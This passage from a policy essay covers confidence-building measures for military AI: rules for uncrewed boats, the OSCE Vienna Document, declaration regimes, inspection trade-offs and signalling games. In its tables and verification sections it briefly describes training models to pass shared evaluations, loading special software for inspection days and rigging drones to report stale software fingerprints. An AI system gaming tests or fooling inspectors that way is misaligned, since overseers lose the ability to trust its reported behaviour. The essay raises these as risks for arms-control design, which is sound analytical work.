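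The report proposes that the United States, preferably with allies, first declare that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft. Small amendments to the US-China texts would follow. A fuller agreement would provide shared radio frequencies, forbid each side from blinding the other's navigation sensors and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles. Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear rule. Shugart also wants a signal to show that a vehicle is out of control, and areas where uncrewed craft would be unarmed. He expects governments to announce these areas during a crisis, because permanent ones would raise the question of who owns the water.

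A rule for uncrewed craft that lose their control link would have helped the destroyer's captain most. It could require the boat to broadcast that it had lost contact and to stop two nautical miles from any warship. If the boat kept closing at the same speed, the captain would still have four minutes to act and a much better reason to suspect an attack. An attacker could stop as required and then speed toward the ship, but the destroyer could use the pause to move away. The rule needs a fixed distance, and Washington has long resisted fixed distances. But this one would be measured from a moving ship and apply only to craft that had lost their link, so it would not push American surveillance away from China's coast.

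### Recovery and responsibility

In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider off the Philippines while the crew of its mother ship, which was nearby, asked for it back. China said it had taken the device to protect passing ships, and returned it five days later. Under the 2014 memorandum, each side is not to board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but it is unclear whether this protects an uncrewed vehicle. A better rule would require the finder to report the vehicle and return it unopened by a set date. Finders would still be strongly tempted to look inside, so owners would be wise to assume that a captured vehicle will be opened.

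Responsibility for an error is harder to assign with an uncrewed vehicle than with a crewed ship. The commander who launched the vehicle, the remote operator, the programmer and the official who approved the software may each have contributed. Contractors run some vehicles for navies, and several countries may own the same model. The simplest rule would hold the state that deployed the vehicle responsible, whatever the cause, and require the vehicle to broadcast its identity.

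The yearly review could then work much as it did for captains. Concern about an admiral's opinion can influence a captain but not a program, though the program's owner can fix it on every boat in the fleet with one correction. The rival could check the correction by watching how the boats behaved the following year. To explain an error, however, the owner might have to show logs that reveal what its sensors can detect.

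### Slow rules and fast crises

Civilian rule-making has moved slowly. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, planned a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2025 and a mandatory one in 2028. In June 2025 it postponed the voluntary code to 2026 and the mandatory one to 2032. The AI incident channel of September 2026 could carry a report of a collision between a drone and a warship, but it includes no rules for how either should steer to avoid one.

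Governments may also drop the rules when they are most needed. The 2024 report, which tested its ideas in a simulated crisis, warns that both sides might do so because shooting down a drone lets a government show resolve without killing anyone. This can relieve pressure, as it did after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019. It can also encourage each side to harass the other's machines more often, and eventually this will happen close to a crewed ship.

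Rules can still limit the damage after governments have stopped cooperating. Indian and Chinese troops fought deadly clashes on their Himalayan border in 2020 despite several agreements meant to prevent them. Both sides generally kept to the agreements' ban on firearms and fought with fists and clubs, which Horowitz and Scharre think probably reduced the number of deaths. Soldiers could see at once whether the other side had started shooting. Under such strain, a rule for drones that depends on hidden software would be much harder to keep than one about where they may go and how fast.

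## Giving notice, exchanging data and admitting inspectors

A captain who follows every rule at sea may still not know why the other side's fleet is there. On land, European governments have tried since 1975 to make the purpose of military activity clear in advance, through notice, data exchange and visits by foreign officers. This system now belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 participating states include Russia, the United States and Canada. The system depends on counting soldiers and tanks, which suited armies that had to gather in large numbers before they could attack.

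### How the European measures tightened

| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises that need notice | Above 25,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | From 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | The host decides | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops |
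| Inspections | None | Up to three a year, with no right of refusal | Up to three a year, plus visits to check declared data |
| Yearly data | None | A calendar of exercises | The calendar, forces, major weapons, plans and budgets |

The Helsinki terms were loose because the Soviet Union mainly wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and it tolerated the military clauses in return. Notice was voluntary, and on Soviet territory it applied only within 250 kilometres of the European borders. During a crisis in September 1981, when the Solidarity trade union was challenging Poland's communist government, the Soviet Union did not fully meet even these terms. It announced the exercise Zapad-81 but left out the number of troops, which was about 100,000.

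Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on the arms race and needed calmer relations with the West. Soviet negotiators had long treated foreign inspection as legalized spying. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, travelled to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspections. The offer was more believable coming from him, since his own officers would have to admit the inspectors. Under the new rules, an inspection team could enter the country within 36 hours of asking, which is too little time to hide a division. American officers carried out the first inspection a year later, at an exercise near Minsk.

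The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data on forces, a communications network and a procedure for asking about unusual activity, according to a summary by the OSCE. By then the Warsaw Pact was breaking up, and a separate treaty on conventional forces was about to require its members to disclose much the same figures. Governments lowered the threshold for giving notice of exercises to 9,000 troops in 1992, when armies were shrinking and few of them still planned large exercises. The 2011 edition kept that threshold, although most European exercises were by then too small to reach it.

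Governments thus accepted the strictest rules when they had to give up the least to follow them. The system ran well for years. An encyclopedia article on the *Vienna Document* gives an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year from 1992 to 2012. These figures show that states were willing to open their bases when hardly any of them expected an attack, but they are weak evidence of how well the rules would work against a government preparing one.

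### Exercises that escaped the thresholds

The Vienna Document makes an exception for exercises held without warning the troops involved. Soldiers who knew six weeks ahead could prepare for a readiness test, so the state has to notify others only when the exercise begins. On 26 February 2014 President Putin ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. It put a large force on alert near Ukraine, and the rules did not require Russia to notify other states in advance. The next day, armed men without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea.

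A state can also stay below the threshold by dividing an exercise into several, held side by side and counted separately, because the threshold applies to forces under a single operational command. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for Zapad-2017, 300 below the level that would have required them to admit observers, though Belarus invited some anyway. Western estimates of the number taking part across the region were several tens of thousands. Counting soldiers could not resolve the dispute because the two sides disagreed about which soldiers belonged to the exercise.

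A state has to accept only three inspections a year from all the others combined. If the others use these up by spring, they have no right to inspect a build-up in the autumn.

Western governments have tried to close these gaps. In 2019 Germany and 33 other states proposed a package of changes, which Russia categorically rejected, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Russia argued that it made no sense to open its forces further while NATO was trying to contain it. It could also point to the document's geographic limits. The rules cover Europe as far as the Urals and Central Asia, as another article on the *Vienna Document* explains, so American officers can inspect bases around Moscow but Russian officers cannot inspect bases in Texas. That doesn't excuse dividing an exercise, but it helps explain why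 Moscow thought it would give up more than it gained from tighter rules.

### The unanswered question of February 2022

Any participating state can ask another to explain unusual military activity, and the other has 48 hours to reply. If the first state is not satisfied with the answer, it can call a meeting.

By early February 2022, Russia had well over 100,000 troops near Ukraine. It had suspended inspections in January, citing the Covid-19 pandemic (Douglas, 2025, *The OSCE as a Yardstick for Multilateral Security*). The excuse was somewhat plausible, since other states had paused visits earlier in the pandemic. On 11 February, Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain its troop movements. Russia did not reply, so Ukraine called an emergency meeting for 15 February, which Russia did not attend. Russia invaded nine days later.

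Russia had been saying publicly that its troops were exercising and would go home. If that had been true, it could easily have named the units and given an end date, which would have embarrassed the governments predicting a war. Its silence was therefore evidence against that claim. The silence was weaker evidence of an invasion, because Russia had also stayed away from a meeting about a similar build-up in April 2021 and did not invade that spring. A government that only wanted to frighten Ukraine into concessions would also have had reason to keep its plans unclear.

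Belarus gave a clearer sign by answering. Belarus and Russia had announced that their joint exercise was too small to require notice and would end on 20 February. That day, Belarus said that the Russian troops would stay. A broken promise about a date is harder to explain away than silence, because others can check whether it was kept. This is a good reason to ask for specific facts even from a government that will probably lie.

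The procedure also helped European governments that doubted the American intelligence warnings, partly because they remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. They could see for themselves that Russia had failed to answer. The procedure did nothing to protect Ukraine, since the Vienna Document provides no penalty for refusing.

### The Vienna Document in 2026

On paper, the Vienna Document still binds all 57 states politically, though not legally. The German Federal Foreign Office dates Russia's permanent retreat from it to March 2022. In January 2023, Russia told the other states that it would not supply that year's data on its armed forces, according to a news report reposted by mamul.am. Ukraine stopped reporting after Russia's invasion, and many other states stopped sending their data to Russia and Belarus.

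Douglas, who interviewed military advisers and OSCE staff, found that most states still comply. Some, mainly on NATO's eastern border, withhold sensitive information from certain recipients, and others answer partially or not at all. Inspections and visits still take place every week in other parts of the region. The chair of the OSCE's security forum reported that states were exchanging data at a high rate, with some exceptions, in a letter included in the OSCE's *Thirty-Second Meeting of the Ministerial Council* (2025). A new digital system makes mistakes in the declarations easier to spot, and Douglas was told that states had become more careful about what they report.

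The system of notices, data exchanges and inspections therefore works better than the headlines suggest, but it now operates mostly between states that do not fear each other. A German inspection in Spain reassures hardly anybody, but it keeps inspectors in practice. That has some value because an eventual ceasefire in Ukraine would need people who know how to check where forces are. However, Douglas reports that several states have cut their inspection units and that experienced staff are leaving.

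Russia seems unlikely to let the OSCE do that job. In December 2026 Yulia Zhdanova, head of the Russian delegation to the Vienna arms control talks, questioned whether the organisation should have a part in a future system, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026). Sputnik's Chinese edition reports that she called an OSCE role in verification absolutely unacceptable after the experience of its Special Monitoring Mission, which watched the front line in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022. The parties could instead inspect each other, as Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia already do under an arms control agreement that followed the Bosnian war. The OSCE oversaw that agreement for many years before handing it over to the four countries.

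### Laboratories, networks and satellites

Biological weapons work is harder to recognise than troops and tanks, because a laboratory that makes vaccines may look much like one that makes weapons. In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, agreed to submit a declaration each year. The declarations now cover high-security laboratories, research on defence against biological weapons, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories, relevant laws and past weapons programmes. For most of the period since 1986, fewer than half of the members have submitted one. In recent years the number has risen to somewhat more than 100 out of almost 190.

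Nobody checks the declarations, so a false one can go unchallenged for years. The Soviet Union filed them while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. Governments also learn little from a missing declaration, because dozens of states with nothing to hide fail to send one, often for lack of staff. They learn more from a refusal when compliance is the norm, as with Russia's silence in 2022 in response to questions that states normally answered.

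States cannot usefully count anything in cyberspace, so confidence-building measures there mostly concern people and policies. Between 2013 and 2016, OSCE members adopted sixteen voluntary measures, which include exchanging doctrines and strategies, naming a contact point, consulting about suspicious incidents and reporting weaknesses in software. Almost every member has named a contact. Reporting a weakness is a much larger concession, because the state's own hackers may be planning to use it.

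The United Nations opened a worldwide directory of cyber contacts in May 2024, and more than 100 countries have joined. Each country names a diplomat and a technical expert, and the UN sends them a test message every six months. Like the American-Russian cyber line of 2013, the directory helps governments ask each other questions, but it cannot ensure a truthful answer about an attack that the answering government ordered.

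Activity in outer space is easier to observe. A convention in force since 1976 requires states to tell the UN the orbit and general function of each object they launch, and states have registered nearly nine-tenths of all satellites. More than 140 states, but not China, have also signed up to the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct, which asks them to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. In 2013 a UN expert group recommended further voluntary steps, such as warning other states of risky manoeuvres and inviting them to visit launch sites.

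Anyone with a good radar can check a satellite's orbit, so states have little reason to lie about it. A satellite's purpose is harder to check. Russia has registered many satellites with a standard statement that they serve the defence ministry, which meets the requirement but gives a rival almost no information. A satellite that can approach another to repair it can also approach to damage it, and the two approaches look the same from the ground until the last moment. The problem is worse with military AI, which has no equivalent of a satellite's publicly visible movements.

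Compliance differs partly for administrative reasons. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) reports that states tend to drop out of stand-alone measures, though measures tied to a treaty weaken if the treaty collapses. Douglas found that OSCE members report most reliably where the forms overlap with ones they already complete for the UN. Governments that want declarations about military AI would therefore do better to add a page to an existing form than to create a new one.

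### What a state could declare about military AI

*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes something similar. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, accepts that an update to the Vienna Document is unlikely soon, so the proposals are voluntary and states outside Europe could use them too. They are based on the observation that a country that finds an AI-guided drone at its border will probably care more about why the drone is there than about how well its software works.

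States already exchange information about their defence plans, and they would add their AI budgets and research, the weapons that use AI, and their doctrines for using those weapons. Senior officers could then question each other about this information at the OSCE's seminars on military doctrine. If an AI-equipped vehicle strayed across a border, its owner would explain the incident through the existing contact points and record the location, vehicle type and fault in a shared file. Miotto does not expect rivals to publish the limits and biases of their software, because this would reveal military weaknesses.

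Miotto cites research on cyber measures that gives this approach some support. It suggests that even unfriendly states may exchange doctrines but are unlikely to let each other observe cyber exercises. Budgets may be less useful than they sound, because governments can count AI spending differently. If an army buys a vehicle for $2 million, including $100,000 for AI software, one honest government might report the whole price and another only the software, a twentyfold difference. A rival could still learn something from changes in one country's figures over time, provided the country kept the same method.

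A larger gap comes from the Vienna Document, which does not cover warships or nuclear command. Miotto therefore leaves them out, although some of the most dangerous uses of AI involve them. A US-China version would have to begin with ships.

In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025), an analyst at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, looks for a model in civilian law. Romansky shares Colin Kahl's doubt that outsiders can tell which vehicles use AI, but argues that exchanging information can still reduce uncertainty without verification if the exchange focuses on behaviour.

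The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts civilian uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans the riskiest uses, such as social scoring, and regulates high-risk uses more strictly than chatbots or spam filters. Romansky suggests that governments sort military uses in a similar way, since no global initiative was doing so at the time. An expert body could then collect knowledge and spread good practice, perhaps with help from the UN's disarmament research institute. The expert body would probably have no power to punish anyone.

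The comparison has limits. The EU can fine a company that puts its product in the wrong category, while rival armies would each classify their own weapons. Romansky also acknowledges that military work is inherently high-risk, so most of the systems that matter might end up in the same category. The categories would be more useful if they were based on what a system does. Software that selects targets is likely to alarm a neighbour, while software that plans supply routes is not, even if both run on the same computer.

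Put together, the two papers point to a short declaration about behaviour. For each class of uncrewed weapon, a state could report:

- whether a person has to approve each attack
- what the vehicle does if it loses contact with its operator
- which official must authorise a change to either answer
- whom to call after an accident.

A rival could not check all of this, but an accident or a captured vehicle might later expose a false answer. The declaration would also work better if it benefited the state that made it. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, through several crises, under an agreement not to attack the places listed, so each has a reason to keep its list complete. Similarly, a navy that declares an unarmed survey drone makes a nervous captain less likely to sink it.

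### A notice threshold for software

The 42-day rule was meant to warn of sudden changes, which yearly declarations cannot do. Troop movements trigger notice under that rule, but a software update requires no movement.

Neither paper sets a number, but a rule specific enough to test could combine Miotto's attention to hardware with Romansky's attention to risk. Under such a rule, a state would give 42 days' notice before equipping 50 or more uncrewed vehicles with software that lets them attack without a person approving each target.

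| Case | Does the rule require notice? | What a neighbour could see |
|---|---|---|
| A patch improves navigation on 500 unarmed drones | No | Perhaps steadier flight |
| An update lets 200 armed drones choose their own targets after losing contact | Yes | Nothing until they do it |
| Five units with 40 drones each receive the same update | Not if each unit counts separately | Nothing |
| The new function arrives switched off, and a commander can turn it on | Unclear | Nothing |
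| An army at war needs the update within a week to overcome jamming | Yes, but it will not wait 42 days | Drones that keep attacking despite jamming |

The rule handles the first two cases sensibly. The third uses the same trick as dividing an exercise, and negotiators could prevent it by counting vehicles across all the armed forces. They could deal with the fourth by counting every vehicle that has the function, even if the function is switched off.

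The fifth case is harder. An army that updates its drones every week would go through six versions during the notice period, so the announcement would describe software that was already out of date. The state could give notice on the day the function enters service, as it does for surprise exercises, but its rival would then get no warning.

The most serious weakness, shown in the right-hand column, is that an update is much easier to hide than an exercise of 20,000 troops, which satellites may detect. Honest states would give notice of updates and dishonest ones would not, but other states could not tell which were which, so the rule fails as early warning. It might still have some value as a promise, because armies take captured drones apart and may find the forbidden function, though only after fighting has started.

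A requirement to give notice would be more reliable if it were triggered by something other states can see. A state could give notice before it operates 50 or more uncrewed vehicles together within 100 kilometres of a neighbour's border, and describe what the vehicles can do. But this could produce more notices than anyone would read. If ten brigades near the border each trained with 50 small drones twice a week, the state would have to send 1,040 notices a year.

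Limiting the rule to vehicles above 150 kilograms would remove most of that traffic. It would also exempt small drones like the 117 that Ukraine hid in trucks and used to attack bomber bases deep inside Russia in June 2025. Ukraine was at war and would not have given notice under any rule, but the attack shows that weight is a poor guide to the damage a drone can do. A weight limit makes more sense at sea, where a vessel must be a certain size to travel far or carry much explosive. That is a reason to try advance notice first with large uncrewed boats and to rely on yearly declarations for small drones.

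### What an observer could see

Miotto expects states to reject observers at AI exercises as too intrusive, but thinks they may agree to demonstrations. The Vienna Document already requires a state to show the others any new type of major weapon that it deploys. A government could demonstrate an armoured vehicle that steers itself around obstacles without revealing its code or training data, and might welcome the chance to show it off. However, the existing duty would not cover many important changes, because updating an old tank's software does not make it a new type of weapon.

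Observers could learn more from watching the operators than from inspecting the weapons. Suppose they see five operators supervising 100 armed drones, and each drone finds one possible target a minute. Each operator then has 20 decisions to make per minute, or three seconds for each. By timing the decisions, observers can tell that the operators have little time to think, whatever the host has declared about human approval.

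The host could also cut the radio link while the visitors watch the vehicles. If the host has declared that the vehicles return to base when they lose contact, they should turn round. The test would be more convincing if the visitors chose the moment and the vehicle, as inspectors choose which site to visit.

Even so, inspectors would be watching the software that the host had installed that day. The Stockholm inspections worked because an army could not hide a division in 36 hours. But a technician can load a more cautious program onto a drone before the inspectors arrive and reinstall the old one after they leave.

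## Deciding how much to reveal and whether it can be checked

A government that wants to reassure a rival about its military AI has to decide how much it can safely show and whether the rival could check it. For example, to be sure that a drone runs the same software every day, inspectors would have to copy its code and come back without warning to compare. Few armies would agree, because a rival with the code could work out how to jam the drone or trick its sensors.

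### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. They argue that states refuse because inspectors would also see things that help an enemy, such as gaps in a base's defences. Monitoring has to be close enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the other side would rather use what it learns to attack or out-arm the host. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions.

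Their model expresses the first condition as an inequality. Suppose that in any given period a secret weapons programme has a probability λ of succeeding, at which point everyone knows about it. If it has not yet succeeded, monitors detect it with probability τ. Let S be the reward for compliance that a cheat loses when caught, G the gain from success and k the cost of the programme. Leaving aside the lower value of later payoffs, the state keeps its word if

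[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ λG − k

With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 8 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k, monitors need about a 31 per cent chance of detecting an unfinished programme in each period. If the programme is twice as likely to succeed in each period (λ = 0.2), they need about an 84 per cent chance. A host that could safely tolerate a detection chance of up to 50 per cent could therefore make a deal in the slower case but not in the faster one. This suggests that deals will be harder to reach over software, which a state can change much faster than it can build a battleship.

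Iraq in the 1990s shows how this trade-off can lead one side to misread the other. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors. The office responsible for hiding weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who searched it thoroughly would have learned how to reach him. The United States was supporting plots against him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and that belief contributed to the 2003 invasion. If they had listed the American acts that frightened Saddam, they would have seen another possible explanation, which is that he was protecting himself.

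States also hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection. An army whose AI works badly may refuse visitors for the same reason.

American and Soviet negotiators worked around this problem in the 1980s. Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time in talks on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them in its own factories. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of other missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes equipment that distinguished two missiles that looked the same from the outside by measuring the neutrons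 from their warheads. The paper points out that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but not well enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

The host could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of a drone's software, which is a short string calculated from the whole program. Inspectors could check the fingerprint again on a later visit to see whether the software had changed, without seeing the code. But the fingerprint does not show what the program does, and a drone could be rigged to report the old fingerprint while running new software.

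Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying, if both sides trusted the inspector to keep other secrets. Better satellites and other sensors also help because they reduce the need for visits.

### Why military AI is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They classified 24 weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology. Monitors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and when the technology is widespread, they also see more that is unrelated to the agreement.

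| | Military and civilian uses look different | Military and civilian uses look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Nuclear technology: agreement is possible with close inspection |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreement is possible with limited inspection or intelligence alone | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: a "dead zone" where talks nearly always fail |

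The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which could manoeuvre close to satellites, and the Americans had no good way to prove that they would not use it as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create an unacceptable risk by disclosing sensitive information.

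A technology can also move from one group to another. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles, unlike the space rockets, were in underground silos, so it was possible to tell them apart by satellite.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. This is a plausible forecast rather than a finding, because their 24 cases leave out technologies that only improve other weapons. The same image-recognition model can count lorries for a port or tanks for an army, and an inspector who studied it might learn about dozens of other products. AI in nuclear command fits their scheme less well. It has few uses and no close civilian counterpart, which should make inspection easier, but inspectors would have to examine a system that states guard more closely than almost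 anything else.

Confidence-building measures set no limits that monitors would have to enforce, but states still risk revealing too much. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments focus on managing behaviour instead of capabilities, although a state may then discover a violation only after the damage is done. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* likewise predicts that negotiators will focus on capabilities they can monitor and on behaviour that both sides should avoid.

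### How far a signal should change a rival's mind

A costly signal is an action that a state with hostile plans would be less willing to take than a state without them. A simple game shows how much difference such a signal can make. Each of two powers decides whether to restrain its military AI or to race, and the numbers are the value of each result to the power choosing.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
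|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If the rival will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is therefore better only if p is above 0.5. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and no signal about the rival's choice could change that.

Suppose p starts at 0.4. Restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so the power races even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint. The rival then declares that it will develop AI responsibly. If a racing rival and a restrained rival would be equally likely to make this declaration, p stays at 0.4.

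Now suppose the rival takes a step that a restrained power would take 75 per cent of the time and a racing power only 25 per cent. The probability that it will restrain itself becomes

(0.4 × 0.75) ÷ (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25) ≈ 0.67

Restraint is now worth about 2.67 and racing about 2.33. If the rival had been expected to take the step and had not, p would have fallen to about 0.18, so a restrained government that stays silent out of caution may harm itself.

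The step works because a restrained rival is three times as likely to take it as a racing one. If p starts at 0.4, that ratio must exceed 1.5 to raise p above 0.5. If racing powers learned to fake the step half the time, p would rise only to 0.5, and the power would have no reason to prefer restraint.

The same numbers also illustrate the transparency-security trade-off, in which a step that makes a rival more believable also makes it a more tempting target. If the step reveals, for instance, how to blind the rival's drones, the value of racing while the rival shows restraint may rise. Once that value goes from 3 to more than 3.5, racing is the better choice even at 0.67.

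The example rests on several assumptions:

- Both powers value the results in the same way and choose only once.
- The rival has made its choice before it sends the signal.
- The observing power knows how often each kind of rival takes the step.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because nobody has a record of hundreds of AI powers from which to calculate the rates. An official can still ask how much harder a proposed step would be for a government that was secretly racing.

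### What a state could show

Several ideas in the table come from Shoker, Reddie and colleagues' *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (2023). OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held the workshop, where people from AI companies, government and universities proposed measures for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. A system card is a document that states what a system is for, where it fails and how it performed in tests.

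| What the state shows | What it reassures a rival about | What it gives away | How the state could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and review rules | Who has to approve a weapon, and which weapons need extra approval | Little, except perhaps what the state plans to build | Grant secret exemptions |
| Test methods | The state looks for dangerous faults before using a system | Which faults it does not look for | Publish a strict test and use an easier one |
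| Accident reports | The state notices faults and admits them | Weaknesses that a rival could trigger on purpose | Report trivial accidents and hide serious ones, or call an attack an accident |
| Model and system cards | What the system is meant to do, and its known limits | Limits that an enemy could exploit | Describe a different version, or misstate its abilities |
| Shared evaluations | Both sides look for the same dangers | Which dangers worry the state, and sometimes dangerous knowledge | Train the model to pass the shared questions |
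| Joint red-teaming | Outsiders tried to make the system fail and could not | Ways to attack it, and the testers' own methods | Supply a specially prepared copy |
| Witnessed demonstrations | The system can behave as the state has declared | Speed, range and the quality of its sensors | Install special software for the day |

States can most easily start by disclosing their doctrine and review rules. Shoker and colleagues suggest that a state could name the officials who approve worrying systems, or list the capabilities that need their approval. An enemy would learn little from either disclosure, but a state racing to build such systems could publish the same information. Publishing the rules therefore does little to change a rival's mind until there is evidence that officials follow them.

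Accident reports can be more convincing, especially if the rival had not noticed the accident, because the government volunteering the report accepts embarrassment and reveals a weakness for no immediate gain. It can limit the damage by describing what the vehicle did and what its orders were, while leaving out the exact conditions that caused the fault. Workshop participants could not settle what counts as an incident or how to ensure reports are accurate.

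A system card could help after an ambiguous event. A 2021 UN report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon, but experts disputed whether it had acted without an operator. An earlier card describing what the drone could do on its own would have narrowed the dispute. Shoker and colleagues warn that rivals have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate their models' abilities, and they recommend joint red-teaming to check the cards.

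Rivals can run joint tests without using military systems. For example, they could study how an ordinary commercial model fails when summarising intelligence reports, and each could apply the lessons privately. This would reveal little about either side's weapons, but it would give officials a shared idea of what an AI accident looks like before they have to discuss a real one. Table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis, could do the same.

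Shared evaluations carry risks that are easy to miss. The workshop proposed exchanging examples of requests that a model should refuse, such as questions about making chemical weapons, but a large collection of good questions could help a weapons maker. American export rules restrict some of this information. Each side would also need to keep some questions private, or developers could prepare their models for the test.

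The workshop also recommended watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated images or text, so that a government could tell a fake order from a real one. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that people can remove these marks or add them to authentic material. A missing mark therefore does not prove that a video is real.

Companies have taken up these ideas faster than armed forces. System cards have become common for leading commercial models. In August 2023, more than 2,000 people tested several companies' models at a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. These steps mostly protect customers and the public, and a foreign general would learn little from them about targeting software. Marijan (2025) notes in *Trust by Design?* that much of what outsiders know about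 AI targeting aids comes from journalists, because the states that use them have disclosed so little. The main advance between rival governments is the US-China AI incident channel, which reflects the workshop's calls for hotlines and incident sharing.

### Whether a promise of human control is empty

Promises about nuclear weapons are the hardest to check. The US-Chinese statement of November 2024, which Lonergan quotes, affirms "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither country can let the other inspect how it would send a launch order, because an inspector who understood the procedure might learn how to block it. A peacetime inspection also could not show that humans would stay in control, because a state could leave an automatic launch function switched off until a war.

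The Soviet Union kept such a system largely hidden. In the mid-1980s it deployed Perimeter, which would have let a few officers in a deep bunker order a nuclear attack if the country's leaders were dead or cut off. Soviet planners had also considered a version with nobody in the bunker. The American public did not learn of Perimeter until 1993. Perimeter would arguably have met the 2024 wording, because people still made the final decision.

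Sceptics can reasonably call such a promise empty. A government that planned to automate its forces would sign as readily as one that did not, so in the game above the declaration would leave p at 0.4. The rival might learn the truth only after missiles had been launched. The wording also doesn't specify how much time or independent information the person must have. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (September 2026) reported a warning from American and Chinese experts that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. In that time, a leader could do little more than give the formal approval that Sun Chenghao described.

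A promise can still work without inspectors. If a leader publicly rejects automatic launch, officers and engineers who oppose it can cite that commitment when colleagues argue that a machine would be faster. Officials can write the commitment into contracts, training and the design of new equipment. Reversing it would then require someone to give an order and others to carry it out, and any of them might object or reveal the change. The effect depends on the country. American planners answer to Congress as well as the president, while Chinese planners answer to a party that already wants tight control of its weapons for reasons of its own.

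A promise also gives other countries better grounds for complaint. If a defector or a leaked contract revealed an automatic launch system, Beijing or Washington could accuse the other of breaking its promise, and countries outside the rivalry might find this more persuasive than a general objection to AI. But the accuser might have to reveal how it knew, a problem Coe and Vaynman mention in arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If governments never complain about violations, the promise has much less influence abroad.

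On balance, the promise is useful as an instruction to a government's own planners but is weak evidence for a rival. More exact wording would help with both. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to both informing and carrying out a president's decision. A joint statement with similar wording would cover an AI system that assesses a warning, which the 2024 wording does not clearly cover.

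Each side could also describe its safeguards in general terms without revealing codes or locations. Marijan proposes that armed forces assess how AI affects the people who work with it, including their workload and their authority to stop an attack. Marijan cites reporting that some Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target, often only to confirm that the target was male, though Israel has not disclosed its procedures. A minimum review time would make a promise of human control more specific. For nuclear weapons, a government could declare that no software may send a launch order and that at least two people must confirm a warning from separate sources. A rival could not verify this, but its experts would have a specific claim to try to disprove.

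In November 2026 Trump and Xi extended the idea to major military decisions that involve AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The broader promise may be easier to test in one respect, because armies capture and examine each other's drones but cannot do the same with a nuclear command post. But a government can avoid the rule by deciding that a strike is not "major".

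### Reassurance as a first stage

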